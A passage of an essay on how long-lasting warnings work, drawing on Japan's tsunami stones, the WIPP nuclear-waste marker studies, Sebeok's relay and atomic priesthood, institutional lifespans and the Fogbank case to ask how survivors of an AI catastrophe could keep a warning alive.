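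In other places, people moved back to low ground. The village of Tōni-Hongō moved uphill after the 1933 tsunami, but its population grew, and after 1960 people built many houses on the low ground again. The 2011 tsunami destroyed those houses and spared the ones higher up. In the town of Taro, the 1896 tsunami killed so many residents that most of the people living there in 1933 were newcomers, with few neighbours left to tell them about the disaster. Migration after a collapse could likewise stop memories from being passed on.

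### What survivors did in 2011

Aneyoshi and Yoshihama became famous because they survived, so they are a poor guide to what most stones achieved. *Tsunami Disaster Tradition before the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* (Sato and Imamura, 2020) brings together surveys of survivors from two neighbouring cities. In Rikuzentakata, researchers delivered questionnaires to 1,560 households in temporary or public housing, and 357 people replied. The researchers tested whether factors such as drills, hazard maps and knowledge of the city's tsunami stones predicted whether a person had evacuated.

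The final model included only two of 13 possible predictors. Knowing about the 1933 tsunami multiplied the odds of evacuating by about 2.6, and frequent family conversations about disasters multiplied them by about 2. If half of the people who did not know about the 1933 tsunami evacuated, the model would predict that about 72 percent of otherwise similar people who knew about it would evacuate. Knowing about the stones did not improve the prediction.

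That does not quite rule out an effect from the stones, since anyone who learned about the 1933 tsunami from a stone would count as knowing about it. But people in both cities were much more likely to have heard about it from their parents than from a stone. The model was also weak, and its predictions were correct for only 61 percent of respondents.

In the neighbouring city of Kesennuma, 981 people replied out of 2,850 households. Sato and Imamura found that knowledge of past tsunamis made no clear difference to how soon people there began to evacuate. People left sooner if they sensed during the shaking that lives were at risk, or if they heard an estimate of the tsunami's height. Sato and Imamura suggest that the old disasters mattered less in Kesennuma because fewer people there knew about them.

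Metoki doubts that the Rikuzentakata survey was a fair test. Only 31 of the 357 respondents lived in the two districts with several stones. The research covered 24 monuments. The official archive behind that list includes a monument to people who may have drowned in a storm surge and a shrine plaque whose only hint of the 1896 tsunami is on the back.

Metoki therefore ran another survey in Massaki, a district of the city of Ofunato where the stones were much more likely to have worked. After the 1933 tsunami, each of the district's 14 damaged hamlets received two markers, one showing how far the 1896 tsunami had reached and the other showing the same for 1933. Eighteen of the 28 markers were still there in July 2022, when Metoki sent a questionnaire to all 1,292 households and got 730 usable replies.

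The average respondent knew 1.9 of the 18 markers, mostly the ones close to home. Six people, fewer than 1 percent of those who answered the questions about 2011, had headed for a marker or similar monument, while 284 had headed for high ground. In answer to another question, 26 people said they had used the markers as a guide while escaping, and 57 more said they had thought of them but gone somewhere else. One resident remembered touching a marker as a child during a playground game, so people could live near the stones for decades without treating them as a guide to safety.

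More than half of the respondents said they had felt instinctively that a tsunami was coming. Metoki suggests that the markers and family stories may have shaped this instinct without people noticing. That is possible, but the survey can't show it.

Neither project counts deaths, and only survivors could answer a questionnaire. A simple comparison of death rates in places with and without stones could also mislead, because people put up stones where earlier tsunamis had done the most harm, so the places with stones would often be more dangerous.

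The same problem affects the villages with the best records. In Fudai and in the Yagi district of Hirono, people have long gathered at a stone every March to remember the dead of 1933. In 2011 Hirono had no deaths, and Fudai had one person missing. But Fudai had also built a floodgate and a seawall, and Yagi used to combine its ceremony with an evacuation drill. Metoki credits the ceremonies and these other measures together, which seems right, but we can't tell how much the ceremonies contributed.

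### When the line is in the wrong place

A stone that marks how far one tsunami reached can mislead people about how far a later one will reach. Metoki identified 34 monuments standing where an earlier tsunami had stopped, and the 2011 disaster flooded or damaged 26 of them. Monuments at temples, shrines and graveyards were flooded or damaged less often, because many stood beyond the reach of the earlier tsunamis. Garnier and Lahournat cite a more favourable count by Hirakawa, in which 73.9 percent of 176 stones in Iwate stayed dry. But Hirakawa also found stones with instructions to flee to "this height" in places that earlier tsunamis had flooded.

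Communities can also pass on reassurance. Sato and Imamura used a government survey that asked survivors what came into their minds when the 2011 earthquake struck. In Iwate, more people recalled hearing that a big tsunami had once reached where they were than recalled hearing that none ever had. In Fukushima, those who recalled hearing that none had outnumbered the other group by about 4.5 to 1. What they had heard may have been true of the past, but it was dangerous to rely on in 2011.

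*Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Seawalls and Coastal Forests* (Nateghi, Bricker and colleagues, 2016) compared deaths and damage in the tsunamis of 1896, 1933, 1960 and 2011. Seawalls more than 5 metres high were generally associated with fewer deaths and less damage. Lower walls seem to have made the damage worse by encouraging people to build in dangerous areas. A false sense of security would explain this, but figures on deaths and buildings cannot show what people believed.

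Taro had both high seawalls and many stones. *Memorial stones of the 1896 and the 1933 Sanriku Earthquake Tsunamis* (Abe, Arai and colleagues, 2016) reports ten stones there for the 1896 tsunami and nine for the 1933 one. The 2011 tsunami poured over the town's 10-metre seawalls and killed about 5 percent of the population, compared with 32 percent in 1933 and more than 80 percent in 1896. The walls, the stones and modern warnings could all have contributed to the lower death rate.

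### What Japan has done since 2011

In 2019 Japan's national mapping agency began collecting records of disaster monuments from local governments, and it now marks the monuments on its maps with a dedicated symbol. In *高知県と岩手県における津波碑の比較分析*, a comparison of stones in two prefectures, Tabata (田畑), Sato and Imamura explain that the agency wants people to learn from past disasters and act on the lessons. The symbol makes a stone easier to find, but Massaki's residents made little use of their markers even though they lived among them.

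Schools may do more to keep the stones in use. Yamada's high school bases its first-year research course on the town's 14 stones. The students study the inscriptions, give lessons at a primary school and lead bus tours for residents. On one route, they walk residents from a stone to the current evacuation site, which shows them that they would have to climb further than the stone. Only ten people joined the tour in September 2024.

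An older example comes from Omoto, where the primary school had a tsunami stone in its grounds and teachers mentioned it in class. The Reconstruction Agency, the government body for rebuilding after 2011, reports that all 88 of the school's pupils escaped the tsunami by running up an emergency staircase to a raised road. The lessons may have helped the pupils move quickly, but the pupils also needed the staircase.

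Japan has also put up new stones, and some already have the same problems as the older ones. Residents of the hamlet of Kawashiro marked how far the 2011 tsunami reached, then had to move the marker because of roadworks. They chose a spot where more visitors would see it, although the water had never reached that point. Metoki found that 48 of the 231 older monuments had moved, including six water-level markers. Aneyoshi's stone was one of the 48, but residents moved it further uphill, so the rule still kept houses out of danger.

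People still visit some stones after their message has been forgotten. During the Bon festival for the dead in August 2023, Metoki checked 250 monuments and found signs of offerings at 55, mostly memorials to victims. None of the water-level markers had any. One person said nobody had taught them what the local stone was for, but they prayed there because it had the word "memorial" on it.

On Miyato, an island in neighbouring Miyagi Prefecture, the text on one old stone has weathered until it is almost illegible, but a Buddhist priest kept telling people that it marked the reach of a tsunami in 869. In 2011 the water reached the stone again, and according to a new pillar beside it, the story helped 1,000 people escape. Metoki found no firm evidence that the stone is that old. Some residents had also trusted it enough to park nearby, where a slightly bigger tsunami would have reached their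 cars.

### What this means for an AI warning

Judging by the stones, an instruction tied to a place can last about 80 years if ceremonies, lessons or everyday habits support it, but a stone without such support often does little. As with smong, the period was short enough for family memory to span, and further tsunamis in Sanriku reminded people of the danger.

Aneyoshi's rule was easier to keep than a ban on AI would be. Residents gave up living near the sea, but they could still fish there. A rule that forbade only the most dangerous kind of AI, and left people free to use computers for other things, would have a similar advantage. But it would be harder to check, because anyone in Aneyoshi could see a new house below the stone, while a neighbour looking at a building full of computers could not tell whether the people inside were training a dangerous system or doing something harmless.

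A limit based on the size of the AI system that caused the disaster could also fail to protect people, like a stone at the 1933 waterline, if a later method made smaller systems just as dangerous.

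## What did nuclear-waste planners learn about warning the far future?

Nuclear-waste planners have tried to warn complete strangers, whereas the people who put up Japan's tsunami stones wrote for their own descendants, who would at least know what a tsunami was. The planners' main tool is the marker, a physical structure that carries a warning to people who know nothing else about the danger.

The most detailed plans are for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository about 655 metres down in a bed of salt in south-eastern New Mexico. It holds waste from making American nuclear weapons, such as gloves, rags and tools contaminated with plutonium. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) treats people digging or drilling as the only credible way for radioactive material to escape. Companies already extracted oil, gas and potash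 nearby. A pocket of high-pressure salt water lies beneath the waste, and a borehole through both could let the water carry radioactive material towards the surface.

### The 10,000-year rule

In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a 10,000-year standard for nuclear-waste repositories and required the most permanent markers practicable. Planners could rely on guards and other active controls for no more than 100 years after closure. The markers were meant to keep people from unknowingly drilling into the waste, and the agency allowed planners to assume that anyone who learned about the waste would stop drilling.

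The Department of Energy had already convened a Human Interference Task Force in 1980 to study how to warn people about such sites. One contributor, the semiotician Thomas Sebeok, proposed an "atomic priesthood" to hand the warning down. Another, the anthropologist David Givens, divided the message into levels of increasing detail. The task force also designed a warning symbol with an arrow pointing down, which some later viewers took as an instruction to dig.

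Sandia National Laboratories, which assessed WIPP for the department, then asked who might live there in the future. In *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991), four teams of four experts imagined societies of the next 10,000 years and estimated how likely each was to break into the waste. One team gave separate probabilities for societies that knew exactly what was there, knew the place but not the danger, remembered WIPP only as a myth, or knew nothing. Two of the four teams advised against marking the site because markers would attract curious people.

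Sandia recruited 13 more experts to design markers and told them to ignore the cost. They formed two teams, visited WIPP in November 1991 and presented their plans two months later.

### A place to shun or a place to study

Team A wanted the site to disturb people before they read anything. Its members expected languages and cultures to change beyond recognition, but they thought human bodies and instincts would stay the same, so spikes and ruined ground would feel threatening in any century. The architect Michael Brill sketched fields of giant thorns, a slab of black rock that would become painfully hot in the sun, and a grid of huge blocks with streets too narrow to live in. The team settled on "Menacing Earthworks", a design with jagged banks of earth, shaped like lightning bolts, that radiate from a large, nearly empty square.

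The square had no focal point because people usually put what they value in the middle of a temple or a town. Team A also avoided obelisks, because people raise tall, straight stones to honour things. It wanted rough workmanship and cheap materials, to suggest that the builders had gone to enormous trouble over something they did not prize.

Team A wrote the project's best-known words, "This place is not a place of honor", to sum up what the landscape should convey without language, not as an inscription. The proposed text for the stones is plainer. It warns of poisonous radioactive waste and forbids digging or drilling before the year 12,000.

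Team B relied more on explanation than Team A, whose layout was supposed to make people want to leave. It proposed earth banks about 9 metres high around the area above the waste, possibly in the shape of a warning symbol, and a ring of granite monoliths inside them. There would be 16 or 32 stones, because a power of two would help later people work out how many were missing. The layout would draw visitors towards the centre, with more information as they walked inwards and the fullest account in a granite building in the middle.

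Team B also wanted people to like the site. It suggested promoting the markers as the longest-lasting human artifact, a gift to future generations, and the world's largest star clock, in the hope that people would tell stories about them. People were more likely to protect and repair a monument they valued.

Some members of Team A had similar ideas. Dieter Ast, a materials scientist, argued in a dissent called "Beauty is conserved, ugliness discarded" that people maintain monuments that inspire awe, pride and admiration. The linguist Frederick Newmeyer wanted a visitors' centre and a solemn memorial to the victims of nuclear energy, because people are reluctant to build on graveyards even when the land is very valuable.

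The Japanese stones give Ast and Newmeyer some support, since the ones that still drew offerings were mostly memorials to the dead. But some of the worshippers no longer knew what their stone was for, so affection may do more to preserve a monument than to preserve its message. There is little direct evidence for Team A's approach either. The team cited research on which landscapes people prefer, which does not show that an ugly landscape would keep a drilling company away. The team admitted that its members were all white and highly educated, and it urged Sandia to test the designs on many kinds of people.

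The teams disagreed less about size. Newmeyer pointed out that today's world is full of durable inscriptions, and few people in the distant future will bother to have another old plaque translated. The site therefore had to look important enough to be worth a scholar's time. He calculated that even a simple bank 15 metres high around the 41 square kilometres reserved for WIPP would need about 12 million cubic metres of earth, five times the volume of the Great Pyramid. He wanted something much larger. Survivors of a collapse could hardly build on that scale, so such a marker would have to be built beforehand.

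### From "something is here" to the periodic table

Both teams used Givens's levels. Level I conveys only that people made something here, and Level II adds that it is dangerous. Level III explains what it is, who put it there, when, where and why. Level IV contains the technical detail, with tables, maps and diagrams. Team A added a fifth level. Its Level IV was a long explanation in plain language, and its Level V was the complete official record, to be kept in archives elsewhere.

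A Level I message on its own is worse than no message. Team A judged that a large earthwork with no hint of danger would encourage people to investigate, so it tried to convey part of the Level II message through the shape of the banks.

Team A's design put curved granite walls between the banks, inscribed with the short warning and the basic facts in Navajo and the six official languages of the United Nations. Blank space would let later people add the message in their own language. Two carved faces, one horrified and one sick, would flank the warning, because people everywhere recognize such expressions. A second wall, made of concrete, would shield the granite from wind and sand.

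The long explanation would be in five stone rooms, four of them buried in the banks so that erosion would uncover them at different times. Each entrance would be big enough for a person but too small for anyone to carry out a whole slab. If people broke up the inner wall, they would find the same text on another layer behind it. The draft explains how radiation causes cancer and tells readers to look for old boreholes and failed seals, and close them, if people nearby fall ill.

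The short warning is best for people who can still read its language, but a longer text also gives scholars more material to work with if the language has been forgotten and they have to decipher it. Putting the same text in several languages would also help them, as the Rosetta Stone did with Egyptian hieroglyphs.

The teams disagreed about pictures. Team A noted that anyone can recognize the animals in Stone Age cave paintings, but nobody knows what the painters meant by them. Team B was more hopeful and proposed strips of stick figures. In one, a person stands upright, swallows something marked with the warning symbol, and then lies dead with ribs and skull showing. Someone who read the panels in reverse would see the substance bring a dead person back to life.

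Both teams planned to use the stars to show when the site was closed. The Earth's axis traces a circle in the sky about every 26,000 years, so the star nearest to true north changes. It is now Polaris, but in 10,000 years the axis will point between the bright stars Deneb and Vega. Readers could compare a diagram of the sky at closure with the sky above them and estimate how much time had passed, even if they had lost our calendar.

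Everyone agreed that the messages had to be true, for practical as well as moral reasons. Team B wanted to mark only the half square kilometre directly above the waste, because people who drilled elsewhere in a much larger marked area and found nothing might stop believing the other warnings. Team A rejected threats of instant death because somebody would touch a stone and survive, showing that the threat was false. It also avoided a large radiation symbol, since a visitor with a detector would find nothing unusual at the surface and might ignore the rest of the message.

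Maureen Kaplan, an archaeologist on Team A, wrote a short story about how the system might work. Two drillers reach the site in the far future and are unimpressed by the carved faces. One of them sends a picture of the inscriptions to a colleague who likes old things, and they start to drill. Their drill bit breaks on hard rock that the builders had placed around the waste. Then their boss calls and tells them to stop, because the picture has shown what is buried there. An earlier crew had lost a couple of people at a similar site before anyone understood the danger.

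The story is fictional but realistic about how people use warnings. The drillers do not read the inscription themselves, but it works because their organization has people who can read it and the authority to call off the job.

### How well the designers expected their markers to work

Sandia asked the experts for three probabilities: that the markers would survive, that people would interpret them correctly, and that those people would act appropriately. Both teams estimated the first two but declined to estimate the third. Team A reasoned that its job was finished once people understood the markers, because anyone who drilled after that would do so on purpose. Team B said it could not guarantee that a warning would deter anyone, and gave the warnings on cigarette packets as an example.

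The answers depended on how advanced the future society was and why its people were digging. The table shows Team B's figures for people drilling for water. The second probability applies only if the markers have survived, so multiplying the two gives the chance that the markers survive and the drillers understand them.

| Technology of the society | Years after closure | Markers survive | Drillers understand them | Both |
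|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than today's | 500 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| | 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Similar to today's | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Higher than today's | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| | 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| | 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The estimated chance of success falls from 72 percent after 500 years to 12 percent after 10,000 for a low-technology society, but hardly changes for a highly advanced one. Team B expected advanced scientists to have little trouble with symbols and scripts designed to be easy to decipher. Archaeologists also had a better chance than drillers in most of the estimates, because they would know where to look for more information.

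Team B agreed on a single set of figures, which conceals any differences between its members. Team A's six members answered separately, and their estimates for low-technology drillers after 10,000 years are very far apart:

| Team A member | Field | Markers survive | Drillers understand them | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ast | Materials science | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| Brill | Architecture | 0.80 | 0.50 | 40% |
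| Goodenough | Anthropology | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1.6% |
| Kaplan | Archaeology | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.9% |
| Newmeyer | Linguistics | 0.65 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Sullivan | Astronomy | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.7% |

All six people judged the same design, but the highest result is more than 60 times the lowest. Brill, the architect who came up with it, was the most confident.

The teams disagreed about how a society's level of technology would affect the markers' survival. Every member of Team A thought that after 10,000 years the markers were more likely to survive in a low-technology society than in an advanced one, which might have the machinery to remove them. Team B estimated the opposite, putting the probability of survival at 0.40 in a low-technology society and 0.85 in a high-technology one.

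All these numbers are expert judgments, which Trauth and colleagues used because no experiment could run for long enough. Each team was also rating its own work. Team B called the estimates the least certain part of its effort and asked readers to judge the design instead. The exact figures deserve little trust, and it is more useful that the teams agreed markers should do fairly well for the first few centuries.

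The first few centuries matter most for AI warnings if recovery takes roughly the 180 to 525 years in Blanco and colleagues' simulations. Team A's estimates for low-technology drillers imply that a warning has a 76 to 98 percent chance of success after 200 years and a 19 to 67 percent chance after 1,000 years. Most of that decline comes from people no longer understanding the message, since all six team members still put its chance of survival at 85 percent or more.

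A rebuilt society doesn't fit neatly into the tables, however. By the time its engineers could make advanced AI, its technology would be similar to ours or higher, and the tables give better odds for societies at those levels. But Team A assumed that scholars somewhere would always be able to read today's major languages, unless there was a global catastrophe. If people fell back almost to the Stone Age and then recovered, it thought decipherment was unlikely without a key such as the parallel texts.

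A gap of three or four centuries would be a much smaller problem if people kept reading and writing. English speakers can still understand books printed 340 years ago. Team B also noted that a society unable to read the inscriptions would probably be unable to drill deep enough to reach the waste. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, which nobody could build without a large class of educated people.

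### Remembering a site or forgetting it

Since the WIPP studies, nuclear agencies have put more effort into preserving knowledge of waste sites alongside any markers. In 2011, the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), began a programme on preserving records, knowledge and memory. The programme's final report, *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory Across Generations* (2019), aims to maintain enough oversight that society does not forget the repositories. A successor group's report, *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025), continues the search for ways to keep later generations aware of the sites. The agency can only make recommendations, and Wisbey, Luik and de la Codre stress that each country still decides what to do at its own sites.

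Finland's Onkalo repository lies more than 400 metres down in bedrock 1.9 billion years old. AP's *Finland's plan to bury spent nuclear waste carries risk to future generations* (2026) reports that it was about to become the world's first permanent disposal site for spent nuclear fuel. The waste will be dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026), which is far longer than the period the WIPP teams planned for.

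For *Forgetting the nuclear waste repository for good as the Finnish approach* (2022), the historian Petri Paju interviewed people from Finland's nuclear regulator, the company that runs Onkalo, the national archives and other bodies. They described the repository as safe to leave and even to forget. On this view, good records are enough, and a marker could become a danger if people later forgot or distorted its meaning. Many of the experts thought that preserving the information was important but saw it as a job for the distant future. Some wondered whether it would take time from more urgent work, or who was responsible for it.

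Paju doubted that the delay was wise, because things worth saving could be lost during the long wait until closure. Finland may therefore be putting the question off partly on principle and partly out of habit. The company's 2021 application for an operating licence did not cover markers, although a supporting report on future human actions included some discussion of them.

Schröder explains in *Preservation of Records, Knowledge & Memory (RK&M) across generations* that deep disposal is supposed to be safe without anyone watching over it. If a site needs no care and nobody has another reason to dig there, a marker mainly adds a reason to be curious. This argument against markers would be weak at WIPP, where people were drilling for oil and gas nearby.

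Team A also doubted that anyone could leave WIPP unmarked. Future scientists' instruments would detect so much buried metal and radioactive material, and the ground above the filled tunnels would sink by at least 15 centimetres. Without a marker, people would find something odd with no explanation. The team added that later generations have a right to know about the buried danger.

Some older warnings failed to stop curious people. Museums hold many frightening figures that once guarded tombs, because robbers knew the tombs contained valuables. But a curious visitor to WIPP does no harm by walking around or copying the inscriptions, since the waste is hundreds of metres below. Curiosity is a serious problem only if it leads to digging, and Team B hoped it would lead people to the explanation first.

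WIPP received its first waste in 1999, but the permanent markers were always planned for around the time the site closes. In the early 1990s, Team A expected the site to stay open for at least another 30 years and imagined that a final design panel would meet in about 2030. It wanted the intervening years to be used for testing materials, inscriptions and pictures. Even 30 years of tests would cover less than 1 percent of the time the markers are supposed to last.

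### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A warning has to survive, reach the right people, make sense to them and change what they do. As a rough formula:

P(success) = P(survives) × P(found) × P(understood) × P(heeded)

The WIPP experts estimated the first and third terms. They hardly had to consider the second, because nobody can drill into the waste without coming to the site. Sandia also asked for the fourth, but both teams declined to estimate it.

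AI danger is not tied to one site, as buried waste is. A future laboratory could be on another continent from the marker, and its engineers might never hear of it. Suppose the chance that a marker survives and makes sense is 0.81, Team B's figure for a society like ours after 500 years. If there were an even chance that the engineers came across the warning, and an even chance that they then obeyed it, the chance of the warning working would be 0.81 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 20 percent. The two even chances are invented, but they show that a durable, readable marker could still be ineffective.

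The planners were also trying to warn people who would do harm by accident. A driller looking for water has no use for plutonium-stained gloves and can drill somewhere else. People build advanced AI deliberately, because they want what it can do. Team A could truthfully tell visitors that nothing valuable was there, but the same claim would be untrue of AI, since later generations might hope to get medicines, wealth or military power from it.

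The nuclear work still applies to any AI builders who have never heard of misaligned AI and would change their plans if they had. They are the closest equivalent to the accidental driller. It offers much less on builders who understand the danger and think they can handle it, because the experts treated such cases as deliberate and left them out.

A warning about AI might also have to persuade everyone. If ten groups were each 90 percent likely to heed it and decided independently, the chance that all ten would do so would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Rivalry could lower that chance further, because a group that held back would see its rivals go ahead.

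Woodruff Sullivan, the astronomer on Team A, suspected that the most effective marker at WIPP would be a limited amount of sickness or death among the first people to break in, a possibility his colleagues' designs mostly ignored. Others would learn from those cases to stay away, and a large disaster seemed unlikely. He wanted Sandia to estimate the likely deaths over 10,000 years and weigh them against the cost of the markers. With AI, people could learn this way only if the first serious failure was small enough for them to survive it and stop.

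## Could an institution keep the warning alive?

Unlike a stone marker, people can follow an AI laboratory to another continent and translate a warning into a new language. Thomas Sebeok, the semiotician who advised the American task force on nuclear waste, wanted people to keep rewriting the message for as long as the danger lasted. His official report dates from 1984, according to Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025), but he had already published a version of the plan in *Pandora's Box* (1982), which described a relay of messages and a group of people to look after it.

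### The relay and the priesthood

Languages change until nobody can read the old texts. Sebeok pointed out that modern English readers can't reliably understand Middle English and can't understand Old English at all. He concluded that no single message could be relied on for 10,000 years, or about 300 generations by his count.

Under his relay system, the people who closed a waste site would write only for their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren, so plain modern English and familiar cartoons would be enough. They would put a second message next to this warning, a plea to rewrite it about 250 years later in whatever form then worked best. The rewriters would repeat the plea for later generations. Archives elsewhere would carry similar instructions, and later scientists would correct and expand the technical record as they copied it.

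Over 10,000 years, the relay needs about 40 renewals. If each had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all of them would be about 13 percent (0.95⁴⁰). A warning about AI that had to last 300 years would need only one renewal at Sebeok's interval, so the relay suits AI better than it suits nuclear waste.

Sebeok admitted that nobody could make later generations keep renewing the message. His answer was an "atomic priesthood", a commission of physicists, experts on radiation sickness, linguists, anthropologists and others that would choose its own members and stay independent of the government. Only its members would know the truth about the site. Everyone else would have a yearly ritual and a legend, which Sebeok called a "false trail" because people would avoid the place out of superstition. The priesthood would also make sure each generation renewed the message, if necessary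 by hinting at supernatural punishment.

Sebeok told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that "atomic priesthood" was "merely a fancy term for a self-perpetuating committee or task force". He thought entrusting the job to the government would be the worst way to do it.

### Objections to a secret elite

The task force left the priesthood out of its final report. In one of the fullest criticisms of the idea, *"Atomic Priesthood" is Not Nuclear Guardianship*, the psychotherapist Susan Garfield (1994) objected that the plan relied on secrecy, manipulation and deceit. The public would live near a danger that only an elite understood, and control over the information would give that elite power over everyone else. She had a recent example of official secrecy in the US Department of Energy, which had begun to reveal that, for decades, secret medical research and weapons tests had exposed unsuspecting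 people to radiation.

Garfield liked the relay, which she considered Sebeok's most creative recommendation, but she wanted to replace the priesthood with trained guardians who would work openly at the waste sites. Her plan depends on the public acting sensibly once it knows the truth, and she offered little evidence that it would.

Even so, the false trail has practical problems, whatever one's view of human nature. If only a few people know the truth, few can notice when the guardians make a mistake. A legend about a curse is also easy to disprove, which is why Team A rejected threats of instant death at WIPP. The folklore specialists Sebeok consulted knew of no parallel for such an invented tradition except the curses on Egyptian royal tombs, which did not work.

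Survivors of an AI catastrophe would have a true story to tell, so they would have less reason to invent one. The smong tradition and the ceremonies in Sanriku both grew out of disasters that people had lived through.

### How long states last

Historians have better records of how long states lasted than of how long most other institutions did. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) analysed 168 empires from the past 5,000 years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half lasted at least 210. Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found an average of about 220 years.

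In both studies the lifespans fit an exponential curve. This means that an empire's risk of ending in any given year does not depend on its age, so one that has lasted 500 years is no safer than a new one. The chance of lasting at least t years is:

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here T is the lifespan and τ is the average lifespan. With Arbesman's average of 220 years, the chance of lasting 300 years is e^(−300/220), or about 26 percent. The table also gives the chances for 180 and 525 years, roughly the shortest and longest times to full recovery in Blanco and colleagues' simulations.

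| Years the institution must last | Average lifespan 220 years | Average lifespan 298 years |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 44% | 55% |
| 300 | 26% | 37% |
| 525 | 9% | 17% |

An institution's risk of ending may not be constant. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes a study of 324 premodern states in which the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. If institutions guarding the warning followed the same pattern, one founded just after a collapse would reach its highest risk around the time industry might be returning.

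It is also unclear what these lifespans measure. Kemp (2024) compiled dates for more than 440 states in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* and cautions that an "end" may be a full collapse or only a change of rulers. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium count as one empire, but every Chinese dynasty counts separately. Chinese scholars went on studying the same classics under one dynasty after another, so a body of knowledge can outlast the state that sponsors it. The table is only a rough guide, and it may underestimate how long guardians could last if they do not depend on a single government.

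Experts on nuclear waste also thought in terms of a few centuries. In 1996 a panel from ten fields, including sociology, anthropology and drilling, considered how people might accidentally drill into waste at the Nevada Test Site. Black, Hooten and colleagues report in *A Common-Sense Probabilistic Approach to Assessing Inadvertent Human Intrusion* that the panel thought official control and knowledge of the site might matter for the first few centuries. The panel expected the two together to be effective for less than 500 years.

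The panel expected people to lose control of the site gradually. Politics could change, money could run short, or society could stop caring about the waste. The panel wanted a review every 25 years and said somebody would have to set aside the money for it. But it based its forecasts on present-day society and technology, so its estimate of a few centuries applies to a country that has not collapsed.

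### What has lasted longer

Some institutions have lasted far longer than the average empire. The Catholic Church and several Buddhist monastic traditions have survived for well over a thousand years. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions established by 1520 that still existed in recognizable form, about 70 of them universities. His count leaves out the institutions that failed, so it can't be used to estimate a new institution's chance of surviving.

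The survivors have some useful traits in common. A religious order with houses in several countries can lose one to a war and send monks from another to start again. Universities and churches also offer people something they want now, such as a career, a marriage ceremony or a burial. A committee that existed only to repeat a warning would have much less to offer, and the waste experts' worry about money and fading concern would fully apply to it.

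Long-lived institutions also survive by changing what they teach. Medieval universities taught Aristotle's physics, and their successors dropped it when better theories replaced it. A university could drop a warning about AI in the same way and continue to flourish. A warning attached to a durable institution will last only if somebody in each generation has a reason to keep teaching it.

The Ise shrine in Japan shows how people can keep a practice alive by repeating it. Since 690, carpenters have rebuilt its main wooden buildings about every 20 years, with some interruptions. They put up the new buildings on an empty plot next to the old ones, so they can compare the two. Each rebuilding trains people for the next, because the interval is short enough for somebody to help as an apprentice, return as an experienced carpenter and perhaps supervise a third one in old age.

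Civil wars stopped the full rebuilding of the shrine for more than 120 years in the 15th and 16th centuries. The custom resumed even though the gap was longer than communicative memory usually lasts. Carpenters had continued to work on other buildings, and the shrine still had priests who wanted to revive the custom. An AI warning might recover from a similar gap if people elsewhere had kept the necessary skills and somebody still cared about the warning.

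Sebeok's relay might also work better with a shorter interval, like the one at Ise. Guardians who rewrote an AI warning every 25 years would have more chances to make mistakes, because they would rewrite it about a dozen times in three centuries. But some of the people who wrote the previous version would usually be alive to explain what they had meant. If one generation neglected the job, the next would inherit a text only 50 years old.

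### How an organization forgot Fogbank

An organization can keep its buildings, budget and purpose and still lose knowledge. Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. Workers made it in the 1980s, and in 2000 the government began planning to make more for the W76, a warhead carried on submarines.

By then, the National Nuclear Security Administration no longer knew how, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant was still standing.

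The agency foresaw the problem and planned to finish a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, and the agency moved money from the pilot plant to more urgent work. It also gave up on the substitute at first, because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could make it again. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The trouble cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year.

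The agency's review of an earlier warhead programme had found that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. GAO criticized the agency for failing to apply what it had learned. Its staff had written the warning in their own language only a few years earlier, but it did not change the decision enough.

The agency denied that it had forgotten anything. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had never lost the recipe and had only needed to rebuild a dismantled factory, though it conceded that the retirements had made this harder. But Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs the weapons, titled its own account "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", as Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes.

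Both sides could be partly right if the recipe was never complete. According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, the original Fogbank worked only because it contained an impurity. Modern cleaning methods removed the source of the impurity, and production succeeded only after scientists noticed. If so, the first workers depended on something they did not know about, and better record-keeping would not have recorded it.

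People learn much of a craft by practice and from other people, and written instructions do not fully capture this tacit knowledge. About 20 years passed between the two periods of Fogbank production, much the same as the interval at Ise, but at Ise people who have done the work teach those who will do it next. The weapons agency got Fogbank back because it had money, laboratories and a pilot plant. People rebuilding after a collapse might have none of these.

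### Founding an order to warn about AI

Suppose survivors of an AI catastrophe founded an order of guardians. Its first members would probably be teachers and engineers who remembered the disaster, perhaps joined by alignment researchers from refuges like those A_donor proposed. Within about 50 years most of them would be dead, and the order would depend on recruits who had never seen a working computer.

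These recruits would need to earn a living. They could run schools, treat the sick or, once people had electricity again, train electricians. Training electricians would especially help an AI warning, because it would put the guardians among the people who would one day build computers, whom a separate priesthood might never meet.

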